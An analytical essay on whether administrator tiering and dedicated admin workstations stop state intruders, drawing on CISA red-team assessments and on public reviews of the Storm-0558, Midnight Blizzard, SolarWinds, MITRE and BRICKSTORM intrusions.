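The separation of administrator roles only partly covered this route. CISA found that the agency had clearly defined its administrators' roles but had not restricted each role's accounts to that role's systems.

Even occasional sharing is enough for a patient intruder. Suppose a domain administrator uses the shared jump server on one working day in twenty. An intruder who controls the server for two weeks has a 40 percent chance of being there when the administrator uses it. Over five months, or about 105 working days, the chance is 99.5 percent. If the agency cut the administrator's use to one day in a hundred, the chance over five months would still be 65 percent.

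Testers with less time may not be able to wait for an administrator to log in. In an example from mnemonic's *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a red team controlled a Windows server where highly privileged administrators logged in only occasionally. The organization arranged for an administrator with the same rights to log in so that the test could continue. This leg-up made the test more realistic, because a state operator could have waited.

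Separate jump servers might not have stopped the team. The abandoned file also contained the password for an account with domain-administrator rights over the parent domain, which sits above the agency's own. Nobody had changed that password in more than eight years, and the team used the account from the employee's workstation. A domain controller configured to accept Tier 0 accounts only from listed machines should have refused that login, if someone had recognized the old service account as Tier 0.

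The agency also had an identity management product that blocked common ways of reusing stolen credentials, which CISA says hampered the team. But the agency had never enrolled some accounts, including the old service accounts, so the team could log in to those with their ordinary passwords. The team also acted through the sessions of people who were already logged in. The agency's defenders did not know the product well and had not tested it thoroughly against such methods.

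The server that ran the identity product was a weak point. The agency did most of its threat hunting and incident response in a separate domain, with a correctly configured one-way trust between the two domains. But the team, which had already compromised the identity server, identified a likely route through it into the separate domain.

A different kind of separation, between Solaris and Windows accounts, worked for a while. The team had first broken into a group of servers running Solaris, an operating system unrelated to Windows, through a web server that the agency had not updated. It took over the whole group and kept access to sensitive databases for months. But the Solaris servers had their own local accounts, so the team gained no Windows credentials from them and could not move into the Windows network.

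The network would not have stopped the team from moving between the Windows and Solaris environments. Once the team had Windows credentials from phishing, it showed that it could do so undetected. CISA also thinks a real attacker could probably have crossed by guessing passwords, because several Windows service accounts had weak ones. The separate accounts delayed the team but did not protect the high-value systems on the Solaris side.

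After the red team compromised the domain, it found no noticeable extra protection on the agency's Tier 0 servers. It also used the domain's trust relationships with other federal organizations to reach a computer in one of them. Even if an agency tiers its own network perfectly, an attacker can still get in through a partner's accounts, or use the agency's accounts to reach the partner.

### Firewalled workstations under central management

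Over three months in 2022, a CISA team tested a large critical infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. The operator's failure is harder to attribute to neglect than the agency's, because CISA (2023) describes the operator's security posture as mature. The team found no easily exploitable service among more than three million internet addresses, could not crack the password of any of 610 service accounts, and found no useful passwords on file shares.

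The red team compromised the domain through a business server that was wrongly trusted. The server was one of 52 machines that stored reusable credentials for every account that logged in to them, and several employees' everyday accounts had administrator rights on it. The team phished one of those employees, took over the server, and used it to capture a domain controller's credential. The team could then forge logins for other accounts.

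Restricting where administrators could log in might not have been enough to close this route, because the attack did not depend on a domain administrator logging in to the wrong computer. All 52 machines belonged in Tier 0 under the clean source principle, because anyone who controlled one of them could go on to control the domain.

The organization had asked the team to reach two high-value systems, which CISA calls "sensitive business systems". These were on separate networks, and their administrators used workstations with local firewalls. CISA lists both measures as strengths. A firewall limits which machines can connect to a workstation, but these workstations also accepted instructions from the organization's device-management software. The team used its control of the domain to take over the management servers, then used the software to gain full control of three workstations connected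 to the sensitive systems.

For one of the two targets, the team found an administrator's workstation with an open connection to a jump server and planned a route from there to the target. The plan relied on the organization's trust in a large block of public cloud addresses, one of which the team could rent. The test phase ended before the team could try the plan.

At the other target, a request for a multi-factor code blocked the team. An earlier login attempt from a different workstation had failed for reasons the team never learned. Control of the domain let the team impersonate its users but did not supply the code, so the prompt was tested and held, though only until the phase ended, with possible workarounds still untried. CISA also assessed that the team could have used existing sessions to reach any machine available to the workstations' users. An administrator who has already entered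 the code may leave such a session open.

The multi-factor prompt is therefore stronger evidence than the jump server. The prompt stopped an actual attempt, but the team never tested the jump server in front of the other target. With a leg-up of the kind the ECB allows when time runs short, the team could have tried its plan and shown whether the jump server would have stopped it.

Another barrier failed because it depended on Tier 0. At one site, only domain controllers could communicate between a public and a private part of the network. The team already controlled the domain controllers, so it used them to cross.

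CISA advised treating systems that manage employees' devices as high-value assets, with extra restrictions and monitoring, because they can control thousands of machines.

### Dedicated workstations held for weeks

In November 2024, CISA (2024) published the results of another roughly three-month assessment of a critical infrastructure organization. The organization's administrators had separate accounts for privileged and routine work, which CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* lists as a strength. They also had dedicated workstations for administering sensitive networks that were outside the internal network or inaccessible from it.

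The team got in through a backdoor on a web server, probably left over from an earlier security test. It then reached shared storage that held the personal folders of hundreds of Linux users, many of whom had privileged access to servers. The folders contained keys, passwords, and a certificate that let the team impersonate a Windows server. That server was one of 42 that were trusted in the same dangerous way as the 52 in the 2022 assessment. The team took over a domain controller about two weeks after breaking in.

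The administrators' separate accounts made little difference because the team had stolen a server's identity, not an administrator's. This does not show that separate accounts are useless, because they protect against a different attack, in which an intruder takes over an administrator's everyday account.

Management software was a weakness on the Linux side too. One automation server held a key that gave the red team full control of six sensitive business systems in six different network ranges, so access to that server could undo whatever protection the organization got from keeping those ranges apart.

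The organization then asked the team to target the dedicated admin workstations. The team identified them from Active Directory data and reached them through the software that managed most of the organization's Windows computers. It could not enter the sensitive networks directly, so it hoped an administrator would unknowingly carry a compromised workstation into one of them. The team kept access to the workstations for several weeks and periodically checked where they were connecting from. It then lost access without being told that defenders had found it.

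The team did not gain access to the sensitive networks, but the reason is unclear. As far as the team knew, either the workstations never moved to another network, or they did and could not contact the team's servers from there. If they never moved, the separation was never tested. If they did, the networks' restrictions on outgoing traffic kept the team from controlling the compromised machine, although a program designed to act without instructions might still have done damage.

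The team also failed to find a path to the network that held the organization's industrial equipment, but it did reach the ordinary office workstations of people who operated that equipment. On one of them it found the login for the equipment's monitoring dashboard, which could be reached from an office computer even though the equipment had its own network. The team opened the dashboard but had little time left and went no further.

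The team also received help. CISA reports that the defenders, once alerted to the vulnerable web server, cut the team's access back to only four machines. The team and its contacts at the organization later agreed that the defenders would stop blocking it and only report what they saw. Any access the team gained or kept after that agreement is weaker evidence of what a real intruder could have done.

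### Access brokers and management software as bridges

The three organizations CISA tested had separated only some of their administrators. Microsoft's incident responders often see organizations that have invested heavily in tiering and still lose control of the domain. One cause is privileged access management products, which store administrators' passwords and open sessions to sensitive systems on their behalf.

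*When the shield becomes the sword* (UgurTGudekli, 2026), written for that team, describes an intruder who went from a compromised help-desk workstation to control of the whole domain in under four hours. The intruder used the organization's own broker and needed no previously unknown software flaw.

The usual mistake is to put the broker in Tier 1 while it manages Tier 0. An intruder who steals a Tier 1 administrator's account can then take over the broker's server and capture a domain administrator's credential when that administrator opens a session through it. The intruder may not need to wait for a session, because many brokers change domain administrators' passwords automatically. To do this they need an account with equivalent power, which an intruder who controls the server can steal.

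Vendors reply that their session servers come hardened, and UgurTGudekli accepts that this makes them considerably harder to exploit. But a Tier 1 administrator who controls the machine can switch off its protections using legitimate administrative tools. He also rejects the cheaper option of sharing one hardened session server across all tiers. He recommends placing the password store in Tier 0 and giving each tier its own session servers. The Tier 0 session servers would be accessible only from dedicated Tier 0 workstations.

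He blames the broker's placement rather than the product, which is fair. But the buyer in his account bought the broker to protect Tier 0 and, by putting it in the wrong tier, gave intruders a shorter way in. The case shows how little time an intruder may need once such a bridge exists, but he does not say who the intruder was, so it cannot show how state operators behave.

Ordinary maintenance can also create a path between tiers. Truesec's *Fear Is the Mind Killer, SCCM Is the Tier Killer* describes a case from the security firm's own client work in which an organization used a single account to add new computers to the domain. Active Directory makes such an account the owner of each computer it adds, and this one had added computers in several tiers, so anyone who stole it could move from one tier to another.

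Intruders can also reach dedicated admin workstations through management software that runs in the cloud. After a test for a client, Mandiant's red team described a route through Intune, Microsoft's cloud device-management service (Van Geluwe de Berlaere, Madden and de Jong, 2024). An application's cloud account may have permission to change device settings, and an intruder who takes over that account can use the permission against the administrators' workstations. The people who run these services may also be poorly protected. TrustedSec's *The Privileged Roles Nobody Talks About* describes Intune administrators who hold permanent rights and work from standard company laptops, sometimes through the same account they use for email.

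In March 2026, an attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, disrupted its network worldwide. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that Check Point attributed the attack to Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran. A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged American organizations to harden their device-management systems.

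### Coverage and outcome on each route

The table grades each route separately. Where a route had no relevant separation at all, the grade is "none".

| Case | Route | Coverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, 2023 | Shared jump server to domain controller | Partial | Not stopped |
| Federal agency, 2023 | Reuse of stolen credentials despite the identity product | Partial | Delayed |
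| Federal agency, 2023 | Solaris servers to Windows network | Partial: separate accounts, open network | Confined until the team got Windows credentials elsewhere |
| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | Business server to domain controller | None | Not stopped |
| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | Management software to firewalled workstations | Partial | Not stopped |
| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | Workstation and jump server to one sensitive system | Not graded | Not tested, because time ran out |
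| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | Workstation to the other sensitive system | Full, for multi-factor login only | Prevented during the test |
| Infrastructure operator, published 2024 | Linux storage to domain controller | None | Not stopped; took about two weeks |
| Infrastructure operator, published 2024 | Management software to dedicated workstations | Partial | Not stopped; held for several weeks |
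| Infrastructure operator, published 2024 | Dedicated workstations to sensitive networks | Not graded | Never reached, for unknown reasons |
| Microsoft's case, published 2026 | Access broker to domain controller | Partial | Not stopped; took under four hours |

Tiering did not fully cover any of these routes. The only "full" entry in the table is for a multi-factor prompt on one system.

Both red teams already controlled the domain when they reached the administrators' workstations, so the workstations had not failed to protect the domain controllers. But the two cases show that attackers can compromise a dedicated workstation when the organization's ordinary management software controls it.

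### The missing test of full tiering

No published red-team test appears to cover an organization that had fully enforced both tiering and dedicated workstations, possibly because few such organizations exist. The earliest talk on tiering that SensePost's tester remembers dates from 2017, but in most of his assessments in 2026 he still finds networks with no internal separation.

CISA's teams do not seem to encounter full tiering often either. CISA says its teams' gaining access to Active Directory is not unusual, and that defenders who can quickly secure and monitor it are rare. Its teams also took full control of both networks in a comparison published in August 2026, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*. But CISA chooses its published cases for their lessons, and an uneventful test may offer fewer.

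The closest example to a success for the defenders is an anecdote from SensePost. One client had put each server in its own network segment and allowed connections only between servers that needed to work together. The testers gained administrator rights on a Tier 1 server but could not move beyond it. This supports isolating servers, but the tester doesn't say how long the team tried or how the client protected Tier 0.

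He also proposes a stronger design that gives administrators a separate Active Directory with no trust link to the business's own. He sees practically no way for an attacker to take over both. This is an experienced attacker's opinion of a diagram, and he accepts that patient state-sponsored groups with new software flaws can defeat even the strongest defenses.

Before a proper test began, the organization would give an independent referee a list of its Tier 0 systems and everything that can control them, and the referee would grade the coverage. The testers would start with an employee's computer and administrator rights on a business server, since the design is meant to hold even if an intruder gets both. They would have several months, and would get leg-ups in place of any longer waits.

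If the testers reached a domain controller by defeating the restrictions on a system listed as Tier 0, that would be evidence against the controls. If they reached it through a system missing from the list, the result would instead suggest that the organization had trouble identifying which systems belong in Tier 0. In a final stage, the referee could give the testers control of one Tier 0 machine, as if they had exploited an unknown flaw, to see how much of the network a single failure exposes.

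### Did the design fail, or was it never there?

Supporters of tiering can say that no team in these reports beat the full design. For some of the gaps, that reply is fair.

Supporters who blame these gaps are relying on guidance that predates the exercises. The shared jump server is the clearest example. Microsoft's 2014 white paper had already restricted Tier 0 accounts to Tier 0 systems, and following that rule would have kept the domain administrator's session out of the red team's reach. As for the management software, Loder had warned in 2017 that software able to control a domain controller belongs in Tier 0, and the same reasoning applies to software that controls an administrator's workstation.

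The business servers that red teams used to take control of the domain in the 2022 assessment and in the one published in 2024 are a harder case. The clean source principle covered them, but someone had to notice that 52 machines in one network and 42 in another could lead to control of the domain. A project that started with a list of administrators and set rules for where they could log in could easily have missed these servers.

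The reply is weakest for the cloud. Van Geluwe de Berlaere and colleagues called their route to the administrators' workstations novel in 2024, so an organization could have followed the established advice and still left it open. *Tier Breakers*, a TROOPERS talk on dedicated workstations managed from the cloud, covers limits in the platform itself that no configuration can currently make up for. An organization affected by such a limit would have a gap even if its staff did everything right, and it would be reasonable to call that a failure of the design as built on that platform.

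A broader objection is that the design requires a nearly complete list of which systems control which others. Suppose 40 systems can control an organization's domain controllers, and its staff have a 95 percent chance of identifying each one, independently of the others. They have only a 13 percent chance of identifying all 40, or 67 percent if the chance for each system is 99 percent. A state operator with months to look is much more likely to find a missed system than a criminal, who may never find it.

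On balance, the CISA reports fit the second explanation better, because the main login rules were absent or incomplete wherever the red team took over the domain. The reports are good evidence that partial separation does not keep a competent team out of Tier 0 for three months, but they do not measure how well full separation works. The gaps, however, were mostly servers and software that the organizations had reasons to keep and had not recognized as dangerous. An organization that cannot list what controls its domain controllers and the workstations that manage them should expect similar results, even if it has bought dedicated workstations.

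## Examining state intrusions at Microsoft, which had the controls

The organizations in CISA's published tests had separated only some of their administrators. Microsoft said it had gone much further, yet two state operators got into its systems in 2023. Storm-0558, a group linked to China, used a stolen Microsoft key to read government email. A few months later, a Russian group called Midnight Blizzard got into the mailboxes of Microsoft executives.

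The theft of the key is the public case that comes closest to testing dedicated workstations against a state operator. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, interviewed 20 organizations and had Microsoft's full cooperation.

### The environment that held the key

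Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes how employees get access to the production environment, where the company runs its cloud services. They pass background checks, use dedicated accounts, work from "secure access workstations" and log in with a hardware token. They get only the access a task requires, and only for a limited time. The environment blocks email, conferencing and web research.

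Employees do their everyday work on a separate corporate network. Microsoft also secures the devices and logins on this network, but considers it more exposed because people use it to read email and browse the web. Company policy therefore said that keys should not leave production.

This is close to the full design Microsoft recommends to customers. *Protecting high risk environments with secure admin workstations* describes the workstation as the only way users can reach a high-risk environment. It also warns that the machine is most vulnerable between the manufacturer and the team that sets it up. Microsoft adopted these workstations to curb credential theft, but they don't protect a key that leaves production inside a file.

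Microsoft published its description of the controls after the intrusion and wrote it in the present tense. Microsoft did not say when each control took effect or how many employees each one covered.

### What a signing key does

When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system checks the password and any second factor, then issues a token that identifies the person. It signs the token with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature with the matching public key and opens the mailbox.

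Anyone with a copy of the secret key can forge login tokens for other people. An intruder who does this doesn't need a password, a hardware token or access to an administrator's computer. State operators had already forged tokens in the SolarWinds campaign.

Storm-0558's key dated from 2016 and belonged to the system for consumer accounts, so it should not have opened a government mailbox. Microsoft traces the mistake to 2018, when it began publishing the public keys for consumer and enterprise accounts in one place. Applications that used the combined list had to check both that a signature was valid and that it came from the right kind of key. Microsoft explained this in its documentation but did not add the second check to the software library developers used. When the mail system switched to the combined list in 2022, its developers assumed the library performed both checks, so enterprise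 mail accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

According to the Board, the key and this flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed, so it was still in service. The company replaced its consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alert to warn staff about aging keys.

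### The scale of the intrusion and its discovery

Storm-0558 read mail at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and kept access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. Microsoft believes the group chose few targets to avoid detection, since the key could have opened far more.

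The State Department discovered the intrusion through a rule its own analysts had written to flag unusual access to mailboxes, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive license. The department contacted Microsoft on June 16, 2023. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruder had stolen ordinary credentials or taken over a device, and took ten days to establish that the tokens were forged. The Commerce Department had not bought the license, so it could not see what the intruder had done before Microsoft turned the logging on.

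Almost immediately after Microsoft revoked the key, the group tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Of the four possible outcomes, then, exposure is the one that ended this intrusion, after a customer's monitoring detected it. Nothing in Microsoft's production environment had raised an alarm about the key.

### Microsoft's explanation and its correction

In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation for the theft. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory (a crash dump). Software should have removed any keys, but a timing error left the key in the snapshot, and scanning tools missed it. Staff then moved the snapshot to a debugging environment on the corporate network. Storm-0558 later took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft,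 but called this the most probable route.

In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying it had not found any crash dump containing the key. The timing error affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft had also called moving dumps out of that environment standard practice, but now said it had only meant that nothing prohibited the move at the time.

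The Board found that Microsoft had recognized the errors soon after publishing the original post and left them uncorrected for more than six months. Microsoft told the Board the errors were "not material." The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found and closed the route could not judge their own risk.

By then Microsoft had developed 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, ranging from an insider who copied it when Microsoft created it to an adversary with a quantum computer able to break the encryption. For each, a team tried to prove how the theft could have happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. The work was still going on nine months after the discovery, and the Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key.

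Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still a looser version of the original story, in which operational errors let the key leave the signing environment and the intruder found it in the debugging environment through the engineer's account. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) still referred only to routes that the company suspected the group had used.

### The engineer's laptop

The 2021 compromise of the engineer did happen, and it is the main evidence for the leading hypothesis. Microsoft bought the networking company Affirmed Networks in April 2020 and believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, which the engineer used on that device. The intruder captured a login token and used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that employee between April and August 2021.

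Once inside, the group looked for documents about identity systems and the management of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft thinks the 2021 intrusion probably led to the 2023 one, because it knows of no other time the group was in its network. The Board notes that Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two.

This was a failure of the clean source principle on the corporate side. The engineer's account was only as trustworthy as a laptop whose compromise Microsoft had not detected. But the laptop was not an admin workstation for production, and nobody has shown that the intruder used it to log in to production.

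### What each route would say about the controls

Because the route is unknown, the theft has no coverage grade. It is still possible to work out what the main candidates would imply.

| How the intruder might have got the key | What that would mean for the production controls | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Found a copy that had leaked to the corporate network | Bypassed | The group was in that network in 2021, but nobody has found a leaked copy |
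| Entered production through an administrator's account or workstation | Beaten, if they fully covered that person and machine | Microsoft found no sign of a break-in, but lacked the logs to trace the theft |
| Entered production through a system that the controls did not cover | Only partly in force | None in the Board's report |
| Got it from an insider with legitimate access | Bypassed | Microsoft found no evidence and thinks it unlikely |
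| Took it before the controls were in place | Absent | The key had existed since 2016, and the date of the theft is unknown |

The leak is arguably the most likely explanation, because it requires no break-in to the best-protected part of the company and fits the group's known interest in identity systems. If so, the intrusion would not have tested the workstations, since the intruder would not have needed one.

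Even if the key did leak, part of the design would still be at fault. Keeping keys inside production was part of the separation, and Microsoft relied on policy, automatic removal and scanning to do it. If a copy got out, the debugging environment became a Tier 0 system without anyone knowing, because whoever controlled it could impersonate Microsoft's customers. The Board similarly wrote that Microsoft had separated its corporate and production environments but had not protected the key well enough.

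The weight to put on the leak explanation depends on how good Microsoft's searches were. Suppose a leak and a direct break-in start out equally likely. If the surviving records had a 90 percent chance of revealing a break-in, finding nothing would reduce its probability to 9 percent. If they had only a 30 percent chance, the probability would still be 41 percent. Microsoft also searched for a leaked copy and found none. If that search had a 50 percent chance of success, the 41 percent would rise to 58 percent, making a break-in the likelier explanation. These numbers are invented, but they show why "no evidence of a breach" is only weak evidence against a break-in when the company had not kept the relevant logs.

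This case shows that a company cannot assume its most important keys are safe just because it has these controls. It does not settle whether dedicated workstations stop state operators.

### Controls that work whatever the route

The Board also found that many of the other large cloud providers had redesigned their identity systems after Operation Aurora, a 2009 Chinese campaign that broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google has since linked the campaign to at least one entity tied to Storm-0558.

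Google now records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can reject a token it never issued, even if the signature is valid. It also replaces keys automatically where it can. Amazon gives each user or role separate keys and uses them to derive signatures that each authorize only one specific action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys.

The Board drew eight mechanisms from these practices, each in use at one or more major providers, and judged that every one would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion. None is a dedicated workstation, but this is not a criticism of workstations, which Microsoft said it already had. Most of the eight limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key, so they help even when nobody knows how the attacker got it.

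If Storm-0558 took the key in August 2021, at the end of its known time in the corporate network, it used the key 21 months later. The monthly key replacement the Board suggests would have made the key expire long before then. Separate keys for each customer would have forced the group to steal a key for every organization whose email it wanted to read. A database of issued tokens would have stopped the forgeries at Microsoft's own services, but this method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

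The Board examined the other providers' designs but did not report any attempt by Storm-0558 to steal a key from them in 2023, so the lack of a known theft is weak evidence that their designs are better. The argument for these mechanisms rests mostly on engineering logic, which is strong here because investigators know exactly how the group used the key.

### Midnight Blizzard and the old test tenant

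Midnight Blizzard's route into Microsoft is much clearer. The US and UK governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft (2024) disclosed in January that the intrusion began in late November 2023 and that its security team detected it on January 12.

Midnight Blizzard started in an old test tenant. A tenant is an organization's own area of Microsoft's cloud, with its own accounts and settings. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the group guessed the password of an account there that had no multi-factor login. The tenant also contained an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The group took over that application and used it to get into corporate mailboxes. It read the mail of senior leaders and of security and legal staff, at first looking for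 what Microsoft knew about the group.

The trust relationship that failed was between the test application and corporate email. Under the clean source principle, Microsoft's executive mailboxes were only as trustworthy as a forgotten account with a guessable password. The application had been granted rights to corporate email that no one had revoked.

This attack path had no administrative separation. Dedicated workstations would not have helped, because an application uses its rights without any administrator logging in. The group could also have guessed the password from outside even if everyone who ran the test tenant had a hardened laptop.

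Microsoft responded that if the same team set up the tenant today, mandatory policy would require multi-factor login. This familiar reply, that the control was not properly implemented, is partly fair, because multi-factor login would have made the group's first step harder. But the tenant was dangerous because it was old, and a policy for new tenants does not secure existing ones. Multi-factor login would also have left the application's excessive rights in place for the next intruder.

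It is harder to tell whether separating the production environment kept the group out. In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. By March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen mail to get into some source code repositories and internal systems, but it still had no evidence that any Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems had been compromised. The separation may have worked, but Microsoft did not say whether the group had tried to enter production, so we can't judge the control from this part of the intrusion either.

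Microsoft's own team detected the intrusion after about seven weeks, much sooner than in the typical espionage case that Mandiant investigated. Even after that, the group kept trying to use passwords and other secrets it had found in stolen emails between Microsoft and its customers. In February it increased some of its activity, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold over January. CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive to US agencies, warned that the group had also taken the agencies' correspondence with Microsoft.

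### Changes under the Secure Future Initiative

In November 2023, Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program that it expanded after the two intrusions. Microsoft says the program took the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. Several of its changes concern administrators' devices and access to production.

Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) describes a system that looks for accounts with permanent access to production and removes that access automatically where it can. The company also enforced stricter rules on the devices of more than 75,000 users. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) gives the number of hardened devices Microsoft had deployed for sensitive production access by April 2025. Later that year, Microsoft moved higher-risk users to locked-down virtual desktops,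 according to its November report, *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* summarizes progress up to that month, and the company's *Securing our future* (2026) has the latest figures, from July 2026.

| Date and source | Devices and access | Applications and credentials |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024, Microsoft | 15,000 new locked-down devices in three months | 730,000 unused applications removed |
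| April 2025, Campus Technology | 98,000 hardened devices in total | No figure |
| November 2025, Microsoft | Locked-down devices required for all production access | About 98% of credentials isolated within their own security boundary; program to reduce highly privileged applications 78% complete |
| July 2026, Microsoft | Phishing-resistant login for 99.97% of user and device pairs | 98.7% of credentials isolated; 1.4 million unused applications removed |

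The rollout casts doubt on whether Microsoft's controls were fully in force in 2023. In September 2023, Microsoft described secure access workstations as part of its production environment, yet a year later it was handing out thousands of locked-down devices a month. The 2023 description also included hardware tokens, but Microsoft reported only in 2024 that it had finished enforcing phishing-resistant logins in production. Some of the new devices may have replaced older ones or met a stricter standard, but partial coverage is still the better guess for 2023 and is even more likely for 2021.

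Other changes address the suspected route by which the signing key was stolen. Microsoft has restricted access to crash dumps from production and now prohibits staff from removing them. It keeps its signing keys in hardware security modules, which sign tokens internally so that the key doesn't have to leave the device, and it replaces the keys automatically. Any contact with the signing systems alerts on-call staff. Microsoft also keeps security logs for its identity systems for two years, which covers the whole life of its current keys.

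These measures would help against a break-in as well as a leak. An intruder who took over a machine that is allowed to request signatures might still obtain false tokens, but only until defenders removed the intruder. Storm-0558 had a copy of the key and could use it from anywhere, possibly for years. Microsoft has since moved the consumer signing service to machines that encrypt their memory, which makes it harder for someone who controls the underlying computer to read a key.

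Removing old tenants and applications is the relevant defense against a repeat of the Midnight Blizzard intrusion. Microsoft had removed 6.3 million tenants by April 2025. It also built a separate set of test tenants with strict access controls.

### How far the figures can be trusted

All of these figures come from Microsoft, and they measure coverage rather than results. Practical 365's *Practical protection learning from Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* credits the company with reducing the number of people in administrative roles, but cautions that outsiders can hardly tell whether the initiative is working. Robert Joyce, a member of the Board that criticized Microsoft, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant work to remove outdated systems and strengthen the foundations. The program is unfinished. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress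 report* (2026), three objectives have reached their target, three are close, and twelve have made significant progress. In April 2025 the company counted 28 objectives in all.

Even when a company isolates a high percentage of its credentials, enough can remain exposed to give a state operator a way in. In an invented example, a company has 50,000 credentials that could cross a security boundary, and one in a thousand of those still exposed leads somewhere valuable. If 94 percent are isolated, roughly Microsoft's level in April 2025, 3,000 remain exposed, and there is a 95 percent chance that at least one is valuable. At 98.7 percent, 650 remain, and the chance is 48 percent. That is a large improvement, but an intruder with months to search would still have about an even chance of finding a way across. Microsoft makes the same point in general terms, warning that the worst failures come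 from several gaps that attackers chain together.

Independent checks would help. The Board recommended that CISA confirm each year which of the recommended practices the major cloud providers follow and publish the results, naming any company that refuses to answer. That would verify coverage, but to learn whether the protection works, outsiders would need to see tests in which a skilled team starts on the corporate network and tries to obtain a signing key or a usable forged token. Microsoft's own red team has studied how the company protects its signing keys, and Microsoft added defenses in response. A detailed account of what that team tried and where it was stopped would be better evidence than any of the percentages.

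## Listing the routes that avoid administrators' workstations

Midnight Blizzard read Microsoft's email without using an administrator's workstation, and Storm-0558 may have done the same. In other campaigns, state operators have used a server that verifies users' identities for other systems, the platform that runs a company's virtual machines, a supplier's support tool, or a router. In each case, the victim trusted a system that was less secure than the systems that depended on it.

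Under the clean source principle, the organization can either protect such a system as strictly as the domain controllers, which widens Tier 0, or remove its control over them, which keeps Tier 0 small. The two remedies don't always work equally well.

### A server that vouches for users

In 2020, Russia's SVR hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring product made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update. The operators pursued only a small fraction of them, including nine US federal agencies.

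Many large organizations run a federation server, which checks an employee's login on the organization's own network and signs a token that cloud services accept. Microsoft reported in December 2020 that the operators used administrative rights on a victim's network to obtain the secret used to sign these tokens, which let them impersonate any of the victim's users in the cloud, including administrators. Storm-0558 later did much the same with a key belonging to Microsoft rather than a customer.

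Little is publicly known about how most victims protected their administrators. Full tiering could have blocked the step from the Orion server to the signing secret if the federation server was in Tier 0 and Orion had no rights over it. But customers often gave Orion powerful accounts so that it could monitor and manage other machines. If Orion had rights over Tier 0, placing it in Tier 0 would have followed the tiering rule without stopping the attack. The customer's own staff would still have installed the malicious update, because it came from the supplier with a valid signature. For those customers, only removing Orion's rights over Tier 0 would have worked.

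### The platform beneath the virtual machines

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, disclosed in April 2024 that a foreign state operator had broken into NERVE, its unclassified research and prototyping network (MITRE, 2024). MITRE later attributed the intrusion to China.

The operators got in through two previously unknown flaws in a remote-access appliance, a device that connects outside users to an internal network. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) explains that the operators used the flaws to bypass multi-factor login and took over the sessions of users who had connected through the appliance. They used a compromised administrator account to gain control of the virtualization platform and ran their own virtual machines on it. These machines did not appear in the platform's inventory and could communicate with both the internet and the research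 network's core administrative segments.

MITRE had multi-factor login, and its chief technology officer said that it took every action the vendor and the US government recommended. Whether its administrators had separate accounts or dedicated workstations is unknown. Clean workstations alone would not have closed this route, because the appliance sat between the users and the platform. An intruder who controlled the appliance could take over a session from a clean computer as easily as one from a compromised computer. Full tiering would also have required administrators to reach the platform by a path that avoided the appliance. That would have protected the platform from hijacked sessions, but it would not have fixed the flaws in the appliance.

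The operators entered in late December 2023, and MITRE found signs of them in April, according to SoS-VO's *VMware Abused in Recent MITRE Hack for Persistence, Evasion*. SecurityWeek reports that they tried and failed to move to other resources between mid-February and mid-March. MITRE has found no indication that they affected its main corporate network. They were therefore confined, but MITRE does not say by which barrier.

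Mandiant found a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions Mandiant had investigated since March 2025, mainly at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies. It attributes the campaign, named after the operators' main backdoor, to a suspected Chinese group and others closely related to it. The intruder at MITRE matched the same group.

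The BRICKSTORM operators went unnoticed for 393 days on average. A few very long stays can raise an average, so this figure can't be compared directly with the median for Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases. Still, an intruder who stays that long can wait for an administrator's rare mistake, much as CISA's team waited at the shared jump server.

The operators hid on network appliances and virtualization servers, which do not support the usual detection software. In several cases they moved from an appliance to the server that manages the virtualization platform, using valid credentials that they had probably captured on the appliance. At two or more victims they then copied entire virtual machines, including domain controllers and password vaults. They could extract the stored credentials without switching the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran. In one example from Mandiant's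 logs, the copy of a domain controller existed for less than half an hour.

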